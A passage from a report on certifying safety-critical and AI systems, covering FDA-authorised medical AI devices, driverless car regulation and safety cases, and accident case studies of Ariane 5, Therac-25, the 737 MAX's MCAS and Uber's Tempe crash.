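Littlewood and Rushby consider their two-channel result most suitable for systems with a safe state, such as a reactor that can shut down. A car can usually stop, but stopping in a tunnel or on a railway crossing is dangerous. For systems without a safe state, such as an aircraft that has to keep flying, they suggest a monitor that disconnects a faulty part and lets another system take over.

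Restricting the operating domain sometimes provides a safe state. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German project for delivering cargo with unmanned aircraft, in which the monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area. This is acceptable because the aircraft flies over unpopulated land. In other cases, the backup only needs to work briefly. Auto GCAS pulls the aircraft up and away from the ground, and the pilot, if conscious, can then continue.

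If nobody is on board to take over, the backup has to complete the flight alone. The developer must then certify it to level A as a flight controller, and it can't be nearly as simple as a program that brakes. Boeing already had such a controller in the 747's control laws, but the developer of a new kind of aircraft may have to build and certify one from scratch.

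## Approved systems with narrow tasks: medical devices and driverless cars

An authority usually has to accept a system before anyone can use it, however good the system's proofs or monitors are. Medical regulators have accepted more than a thousand products that contain AI, nearly all with a narrow task, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. The public records of these products show how a narrow scope affected the evidence their makers had to produce. The records are weaker evidence that the narrow scope got the products approved, because they leave out products that failed or were never submitted.

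### An eye test for one disease

Diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, is a leading cause of blindness. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the picture. A clinic staff member takes four photographs, and the software gives one of three results: it detected more than mild retinopathy, it did not, or the pictures are not good enough.

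The FDA's text, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes, limits the test to adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and to one camera, the Topcon NW400. Drug Discovery and Development adds that clinics should not use the test during pregnancy, when the disease can progress very rapidly, and that patients still need complete eye examinations at ages 40 and 60.

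Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The clinics' own staff took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider and better ones, which a specialist reading centre graded to establish the right answers. The team could fully analyse 819 people:

| | Software detected disease | Software did not | Total |
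|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| None or mild | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The sensitivity (the share of diseased people whom the test catches) was 87.2% after statistical adjustment, against a target of 85%. The specificity (the share of healthy people whom it clears) was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. The company had discussed both targets with the FDA beforehand. The sensitivity met its target only narrowly, and its 95% confidence interval goes down to 81.8%. A nearly identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset, where the right answers came from the same pictures that the software saw. Laboratory results were not a reliable guide to performance in clinics, even for a very narrow product.

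The trial could be this small because the test looks for a single, fairly common disease. Only 11 of the 819 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. At that rate, the team would have needed about 14,700 participants to find 198 such people, the number it had with retinopathy. Selective recruitment could reduce that number, but a second disease would still need its own reference examination and targets.

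This narrowness has drawbacks for patients. The software did not flag six of the 11 people with enlarged optic cups, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had some form of glaucoma. A patient who hears that the test found nothing may wrongly conclude that their eyes are healthy.

Other makers also had to run trials, even though their tests had a narrow task. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three pivotal studies of a competing diabetic retinopathy test, with more than 1,200 patients in total. Updating an existing test can be much cheaper. When IDx-DR's maker submitted a later version to the FDA, it stated that the changes did not affect clinical performance and cited the original trial, according to Innolitics.

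### The usual route, and plans for later changes

Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,614 AI devices as of September 2026. Of these, 1,230 are for radiology. The FDA authorised them by three routes:

| Route | When it applies | AI devices |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | 1,553 |
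| De Novo | The device is new, with low to moderate risk | 40 |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | 21 |

IDx-DR went through De Novo because nothing like it existed. Makers of similar tests could then use the 510(k) route, citing IDx-DR as their "predicate", the existing device to which they claim equivalence. This route often requires no new clinical trial, which can save the maker a great deal, but clearance is also weaker evidence that a device helps patients. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, the researcher Ordóñez stresses that equivalence to an existing product does not mean that using the device makes patients better off.

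A maker normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan reduces this burden. The maker describes future changes and the tests each must pass, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. According to an FDA clearance letter, changes consistent with the plan need no new submission, but a major change to the intended use still requires one.

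UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists six categories of permitted change to the app. The company may update default values such as the target range for blood glucose, add newly approved insulins, add languages, and accept readings from new sources. It may also add dosing features, such as counting the carbohydrates in a meal. After each change, the software must pass every automated test, and data from a new source must match hand-entered values exactly. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

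An insulin calculator can meet such strict conditions because its developer can specify the correct output. A developer who retrains an image classifier can't require every answer to stay the same, because retraining is usually meant to change some of them. The plan for a classifier would instead have to limit its error rates, and the developer would need new labelled images to measure them.

### Broad models in narrow products

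UpDoc comes closest to being an authorised generative device, meaning one whose AI produces new content such as text or pictures. Patients talk to it by voice or text. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose within a plan set by the patient's doctor. UpDoc's maker calls it the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing language models.

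A government spokesperson, however, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI, and Mesko agrees. The disagreement seems to be about what the FDA authorised. In its summary, the agency mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model, and it classed the app as a drug-dose calculator. A product on the market evidently includes a language model, but the FDA has not approved one to make medical decisions.

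FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) records that the agency received UpDoc's application on 29 September 2025 and cleared it 85 days later, on 23 December. The company submitted usability studies, a risk analysis and software tests, but no clinical study. IDx-DR needed a trial of 900 people, even though its software is far smaller than a typical language model. The difference came from what each product decides and whether it had a predicate, and had little to do with model size.

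Keeping the dosing separate works much like the runtime monitors that guard a complex controller, and has a similar weakness. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the language model records 150, the calculator will correctly compute the dose for 150 instead of 115. The doctor's maximum dose limits the harm but doesn't prevent the mistake. None of the six permitted changes covers replacing the language model, so the company would have to decide under the ordinary rules whether that needs a new submission.

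Foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks, have also reached the market in restricted form. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports the clearance of software built on such a model. The software marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays but does not write the radiology report. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, describes it as reportedly one of the first of its kind for chest X-rays and names lung nodules and collapsed lungs among its findings.

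Software that writes radiology reports does not yet have FDA authorisation. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a tool from the company Aidoc. A competitor, Harrison.ai, announced the same designation in late November in the press release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a maker more help from the FDA during development and review, but does not permit sales. Harrison.ai states that only 16% of devices with the designation have ever received authorisation. In the company's pilot study, draft reports cut radiologists' reporting time by 49%. In a separate internal test, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. Neither figure measures how often radiologists accept a false finding in a draft.

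### Evidence for open-ended devices

The FDA's advisers met in November 2024 to discuss medical devices that use generative AI. According to Awesome Capital (2024), a blog that reposted a news account, they wanted the agency to develop ways to measure how correct a model is overall, how effective its output is given what users type, and what harm it could cause. They also asked for monitoring after release.

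In August 2026 the FDA published a more detailed discussion paper on regulating generative AI devices. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the paper's central concern, that these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual kind of testing to be practical. The agency is therefore considering assessing them somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, who also qualify without being tested on every possible case.

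Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes two stages of testing before release. In the first, the maker tests the finished product on up to ten aspects of performance, including medical knowledge, arithmetic, recognising emergencies and staying within scope. The scope tests would include attempts to get the device to do something else; for example, testers might try to get advice on drug doses from a hospital's dictation model. Refusing legitimate requests would also count as a failure. The second stage tests the device on real or realistic cases, using methods that range from a review of old patient records to a full clinical trial.

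The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, similar to aviation's assurance levels. A model's small size would not reduce that amount. A narrow function could still be cheaper to certify, because the maker would choose what to test based on the intended use. For example, a device that can't take actions would presumably not need the tests for AI agents.

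The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly favours this. The change would reduce the advantage of narrow devices, because makers of broad ones could postpone some of the evidence that is hardest for them to produce. None of this is policy yet, and FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is for discussion only and is not draft guidance.

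### A driverless service and its safety case

A medical device can be designed for a single disease, but a driverless car has to steer, brake, obey signals and avoid people whichever public road it uses. Its developer therefore has much less freedom to leave out functions, but can simplify the operating domain instead.

Suppose a company plans a taxi service on 50 square kilometres of mapped city streets, with speed limits up to 50 km/h and no service in snow or heavy rain. It first lists the hazards the cars could meet, such as cyclists, roadworks, ambulances and children running out between parked vehicles. For each hazard, it sets a standard and tests the software in simulation, on a closed track and on the streets with a trained driver aboard. The safety case combines these results with evidence about the hardware, the remote staff and how the company will handle incidents. The company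 also has to show that a car will detect when it is about to leave these operating conditions, for example because heavy rain has begun, and will stop somewhere safe.

Regulators sometimes limit a permit to specific operating conditions. In 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Cruise to run driverless cars on certain San Francisco streets between 10 pm and 6 am, at no more than 30 miles an hour and in weather no worse than light rain and fog.

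How much of the evidence the company must redo when it expands depends on what it adds. The logic of a safety case suggests roughly this division:

| Evidence | A similar district | A motorway | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map and local traffic rules | New | New | Mostly reusable |
| List of hazards | Check for additions, such as trams | Largely new | Largely new |
| Sensor range and braking | Reusable | New | New |
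| Plan for stopping safely | Check | New | Check |
| Crash record of the existing service | Fairly relevant | Barely relevant | Barely relevant |

A motorway needs so much new evidence mainly because cars travel faster there. With the braking figures used earlier for a car guarded by a monitor, the car needs 30 metres to stop from 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and 105 metres from 30 metres per second (108 km/h). At the higher speed, its sensors must therefore detect obstacles more than three times as far away. Stopping in the lane when something fails may be acceptable on a quiet street, but it could cause a fatal crash on a motorway.

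Expansion can also require a company to repeat earlier tests. If the company retrains its driving software to handle motorways, it has to repeat the city tests too, because the new version will also drive the old streets. If it adds a district without changing the software, it doesn't have to repeat them.

Waymo, the largest American operator, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. It did not offer motorway trips to the public until November 2025, nearly two years after it began carrying employees on motorways without a driver. Waymo's researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These results support the claim that the service is safer than human drivers within its domain, although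 the company did the analysis itself. The comparison covers only ordinary streets, so it provides little evidence about motorways. By Kalra and Paddock's calculations, it also covers too few miles for a conclusion about deaths.

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two texts, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One is UN Regulation 185, for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some smaller vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which is also open to countries where makers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, the rules also cover vehicles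 with nobody on board to take over.

A maker must have a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks. It must also test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor its vehicles after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the safety case must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. A maker therefore can't make approval easier by leaving out a function, such as reacting to cyclists, unless it also keeps the vehicle off roads where cyclists ride.

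Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, points out that the rules do not set a single performance threshold. A narrow domain could therefore reduce the work, because the maker needs evidence only for the places and conditions it claims. But the saving is hard to predict, because each authority has to judge whether the maker's argument is good enough. Draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs describes may help, as it covers how to show that a simulation is credible and which incidents makers must report. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, a motoring federation, regards the rules as a beginning and expects them to need refinement.

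### Wide availability with a human supervisor

Tesla, by contrast, sells a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which works on most American roads, but the driver has to keep watching and remains responsible. Tesla did not need a regulator's approval before releasing it in the United States. UN rules cover supervised systems and driverless ones in separate regulations. In terms of the six meanings of "simple", Tesla restricted the system's authority to act and left its operating domain wide, while Waymo did the reverse.

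The safety of a supervised system depends on the driver as well as the software. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 miles and the driver fails to correct one in 100 of these mistakes. An uncorrected mistake then occurs once in 100,000 miles. If the software improves tenfold but drivers become less attentive and fail to correct one mistake in ten, that rate stays the same. People are poor at watching for rare events, as the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed. In October 2025 the American road-safety regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's supervised system had run red lights or driven into opposing lanes.

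Having drivers supervise the software lets a company collect experience from far more places than a small driverless taxi service can, which makes rare situations easier to find. But the crash rate from those miles measures the software and the driver together. To show how the software would perform alone, the company would also have to record every intervention and work out what would have happened without it.

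Tesla narrowed the domain when it began to give its software more authority. Its Austin taxi service opened in June 2025 in only part of the city, with an employee in each car.

### Why narrow products dominate the lists

If companies submit far more narrow products than broad ones, most approved products will be narrow even if authorities treat both kinds alike. For example, if companies submit 100 narrow products and five broad ones, and the authority approves 80% of each, it will approve 80 narrow products and four broad ones. Determining whether scope affects the chance of approval would require knowing how many products of each kind companies submitted, and the FDA does not publish a list of the applications it turns down.

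Companies also have other reasons to make narrow products. The 510(k) route favours devices that resemble earlier ones, most of which are narrow. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 502 of 740 companies have only one authorised device, and a small company may be unable to afford trials for several diseases. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that many companies are keeping their generative tools outside the FDA's remit, for example by sticking to administrative tasks, because nobody wants to be the first to test the process. The lack of authorised generative devices is therefore partly due to a lack of applications.

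Companies that have tried both narrow and broad products provide better evidence. Harrison.ai has clearance for two of its four devices with breakthrough status, but not for the one that drafts reports. That device is newer, though, so it may only need more time. Tesla's narrower domain in Austin is more persuasive, because its software could already drive almost anywhere and the company had strong commercial reasons to offer the taxis widely. UpDoc's design also suggests that narrowing the approved function makes certification easier. DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) describes UpDoc's narrow scope and fixed clinical limits as a sign of where the FDA is heading.

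### Use outside the approved domain

An approval covers a device's intended use, but American doctors may generally use an authorised device for purposes the FDA has not reviewed, which is known as off-label use. A clinic could give the eye test to a pregnant patient, and the software would receive much the same photographs as it does for other patients. Trials often provide no evidence about pregnant patients. Ordóñez told AuntMinnie that in one review of AI devices, a third of the radiology trials and 42% of the cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant people.

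A maker can block some of these uses. IDx-DR checks the focus, colour and exposure of each picture and gives no result if the quality is too low. In the trial it rejected the pictures of 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease. Giving no result is safer than guessing, but it affects some patients more than others. Nearly half of the people whose results the team could not analyse had cloudy lenses or lenses that could not be graded, compared with a tenth of the others. A clinic with many elderly patients, who are more likely to have cloudy lenses, would therefore benefit less from the test than the average figures suggest.

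Conditions can also change after testing, even if nobody misuses the product. DHInsights lists changes in patients, changes in data and updates to the underlying model as reasons to retest generative devices after release. There is no settled answer on who should do this. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that makers should be responsible for keeping their products working well, but that this doesn't always happen.

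A driverless car can end up outside its operating domain because conditions around it change. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars did this at once that requests piled up, and cars stood still in the road until the company suspended the service. The streets were on the map and the weather was within limits, but the safety of the service also depended on how many cars would need help at the same time.

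## Accident reports: unneeded functions and harmful simplifications

Accident reports rarely cover systems that worked, just as lists of approved products leave out systems that failed. An unneeded function that runs for 20 years without doing harm never gets a report, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate how often such functions cause accidents. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an international panel called the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) examined how the FAA had certified it. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, a figure that depends on records of all the safe flights. There is no similar count for software with unneeded functions. But investigators can trace how a particular design decision led to an accident, and sometimes they can test whether a different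 decision would have prevented it.

### Ariane 5: software that had finished its job

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Jacques-Louis Lions chaired the inquiry, and its report, *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to a function that was useful only before liftoff.

Two identical guidance units, one active and one on standby, measured the rocket's direction and movement. Before launch, each unit has to align itself, which means working out which way is down and which way is north. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 5 it nevertheless kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, with these consequences:

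1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as its predecessor, Ariane 4. One number in the alignment calculation depends on that speed, and it grew much larger than it ever had on Ariane 4.
2. The program tried to convert this number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was too large, and the program had no instructions for handling the error.
3. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit, which ran the same program, followed about 0.05 seconds later.
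4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the boosters tore loose, and the self-destruct system fired.

On earlier Ariane rockets, running the alignment function for so long let the launch team restart quickly if the countdown stopped in the last few seconds. Without it, they would have had to repeat the normal alignment, which takes at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 is prepared for launch differently and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the software would be the same as Ariane 4's. Lions presumes that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on that rocket.

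Their caution was understandable, because even a small change, such as deleting code, can take a lot of work to verify, as the seL4 team found. But the software's good record came from Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the number below the limit. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance unit's requirements.

The tests had the same gap. Engineers tested the units in harsher environments than they expected on Ariane 5, but never with a simulated Ariane 5 flight. In simulations of the whole flight, they replaced the units with software models, partly because they considered the units fully qualified. After the accident, engineers ran the guidance software with the real flight path and reproduced the failure. This is strong evidence that the board found the right cause and that such a test would have revealed it beforehand. Aviation's rules on unused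 code might not have helped, because the alignment code did run and traced to a requirement, although that requirement was obsolete.

ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* starts with the board's first recommendation, which was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off. More generally, the board wanted no software function to run in flight unless it is needed. In most of its other 13 recommendations, the board asked for additions such as more realistic tests, outside reviewers and backup capabilities.

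Unneeded software was only part of the problem. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They believed the other three could not get too large. Leaving out a check to save computing time is also a simplification, and the missing check would probably have saved the rocket even with the alignment function running. The mistake looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. Lions points out that the project's reviews resolved thousands of other problems and that software design errors of this type are hard to detect.

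### Therac-25: safety left to the software

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which led to deaths and serious injuries. Leveson's *Medical Devices* notes that the accidents were never officially investigated, so the public record of how the manufacturer developed the software is incomplete.

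The Therac-25 could treat patients with an electron beam, or with X-rays made by firing a much more intense beam at a target. If the intense beam came on without the target in place, the patient could receive a huge overdose. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 used software only to make manual operation more convenient. They also had hardware interlocks, which physically prevent the beam from coming on when the machine is in a dangerous state. The designers of the Therac-25 removed many of these interlocks and relied on software instead. The machine therefore had fewer safety devices, but its software had much more control because little else could stop the beam.

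Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the manufacturer's first safety analysis left out the software, although nearly all of the machine's safety now depended on it. When patients began to suffer overdoses, investigators examined only the hardware.

The Therac-20's software contained one of the same errors as the Therac-25's, but the error did no harm there because independent hardware circuits kept the beam off. The manufacturer eventually added similar protection to the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner describe a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse, whatever the software is doing. It works like the simple monitors that guard complex controllers.

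Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 unusual because coding errors contributed to its accidents. They observe that most accidents involving computers result from mistakes in the requirements, such as overlooked conditions. This limits what simplicity can achieve, because a short program can still implement a bad requirement.

### MCAS: one sensor and an outdated hazard rating

The two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, a function in the flight control computer that tilts the horizontal tail to push the aircraft's nose down. It acts when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, gets too high. Boeing added it so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s.

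MCAS had simple inputs and used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on any flight. On the Lion Air flight that crashed off Indonesia, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Each time the pilots countered it with the electric trim switches, it could start again five seconds later.

Boeing could use a single sensor because it had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a grade that allows one failure per 100,000 flight hours. Over 17 years and 240 million flight hours, the 737 fleet had recorded about 25 stall warnings, mostly caused by faulty angle-of-attack sensors. That is roughly one per 10 million hours, a hundredth of the rate allowed for a major failure. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a single sensor, because the recorded rate is a hundred times the limit for catastrophic failures and no single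 fault is allowed to cause one.

The rating depended in turn on how far MCAS could move the tail. The original design limited this movement to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, so that two uncorrected activations could push the tail to its nose-down stop. But in the simulator tests that supported the rating, pilots dealt only with an unwanted movement of 0.6 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed pilots would fully correct each one.

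JATR found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessment as the design changed. Boeing had also reused assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking them thoroughly, and the documents it gave the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function. According to Courthouse News, FAA staff involved in flight tests knew that MCAS had changed, but certification engineers told a government inspector that they did not. The FAA therefore certified an aircraft whose safety case partly described an earlier and much weaker version of MCAS.

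Boeing made two other simplifications that removed checks. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing designed this cutout not to work while MCAS was operating. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual, with the FAA's agreement, on the grounds that it worked automatically. This shortened the manual, but the safety assessment assumed that pilots would correct an MCAS failure, even though they hadn't been told about MCAS.

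The FAA's review (2021) before the MAX returned to service lists MCAS's use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and its repeated commands as the second. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors, so the fix made MCAS more complex.

The single sensor's contribution is harder to determine. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), Indonesian investigators listed it as one of nine contributing factors. They counted anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, a definition that does not rank the factors. The aircraft had the same sensor fault on its previous flight, but that crew switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The single sensor made the accident possible, but the outcome also depended on what the pilots understood.

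### Tempe: the emergency braking that Uber switched off

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike the other three systems, Uber's relied partly on machine learning. It also had a narrow operating domain, since the car could drive itself only on mapped routes, at up to 45 miles an hour, and Uber did not allow tests in snow or heavy rain. The crash happened on an 11.2-mile loop that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. That is roughly 560,000 miles, or about 0.2% of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated a company would need to drive to show that its cars cause no more deaths than human drivers do.

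The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the Uber test car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although its test drivers had occasionally met people doing so. The car was restricted to a few familiar streets, and its operating domain excluded snow and motorways, but it could still meet jaywalkers, whom it could not handle.

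The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid sudden braking after false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second. After that, it would brake hard only if braking could still prevent the collision, and by then it was too late. The person in the driver's seat, who was supposed to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so the two could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Switching off Volvo's systems solved these problems and left fewer connections between parts. But the NTSB concluded that Uber had done so "without replacing their full capabilities", and had therefore removed a layer of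 protection.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. In the actual crash, the car hit her at 39 miles an hour. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a separate track test with a crash dummy gave similar results. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and left Volvo's braking on, so Uber could have resolved the conflict earlier without losing the safeguard.

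The crash had causes besides the missing brake. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which removed another safeguard.

No authority had assessed the design before the crash. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) reported that the federal road-safety regulator neither tested nor certified self-driving cars before companies put them on the road. Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission to test with a person in the car. We therefore cannot know whether certification reviewers would have objected to the missing brake.

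### Telling an unneeded function from a safeguard

Removing an unneeded function is different from removing redundancy, a safeguard or an independent check, but the two can look the same in normal operation because neither may change the result. This is why debloating tools can delete error handlers. The difference shows when something else fails:

| Part | When everything works | When something else fails |
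|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5's alignment function after lift-off | Contributes nothing | Contributes nothing |
| Hardware interlocks on the earlier Therac machines | Let the treatment proceed | Keep the beam off if the software makes a dangerous mistake |
| A second sensor for MCAS | Agrees with the first | Reveals that one of the two is wrong |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Stays idle | Brakes when the main system does not |

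A developer can therefore check whether any possible failure would have worse consequences without the part. If none would, removing the part saves work and eliminates a possible cause of accidents. If some would, removing it makes the product more dangerous but may still make certification cheaper, because there is less to analyse, so a lower certification cost is not evidence that a simplification is safe.

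The check depends on how well the developer understands the failures. It would have produced the wrong result for MCAS's second sensor while Boeing believed pilots could easily correct an unwanted activation. The developer also has to repeat the check when the design changes, because a second sensor matters much more when MCAS can move the tail by 2.5 degrees than by 0.6.

Safeguards can also cause accidents. The rule that shut down Ariane 5's guidance units was meant for random hardware faults, where one unit breaks and the other can take over. But both units ran into the same software error, so the rule shut down two working computers. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best available data instead. A developer who keeps a safeguard therefore has to state which failures it protects against and check what it does during other failures.
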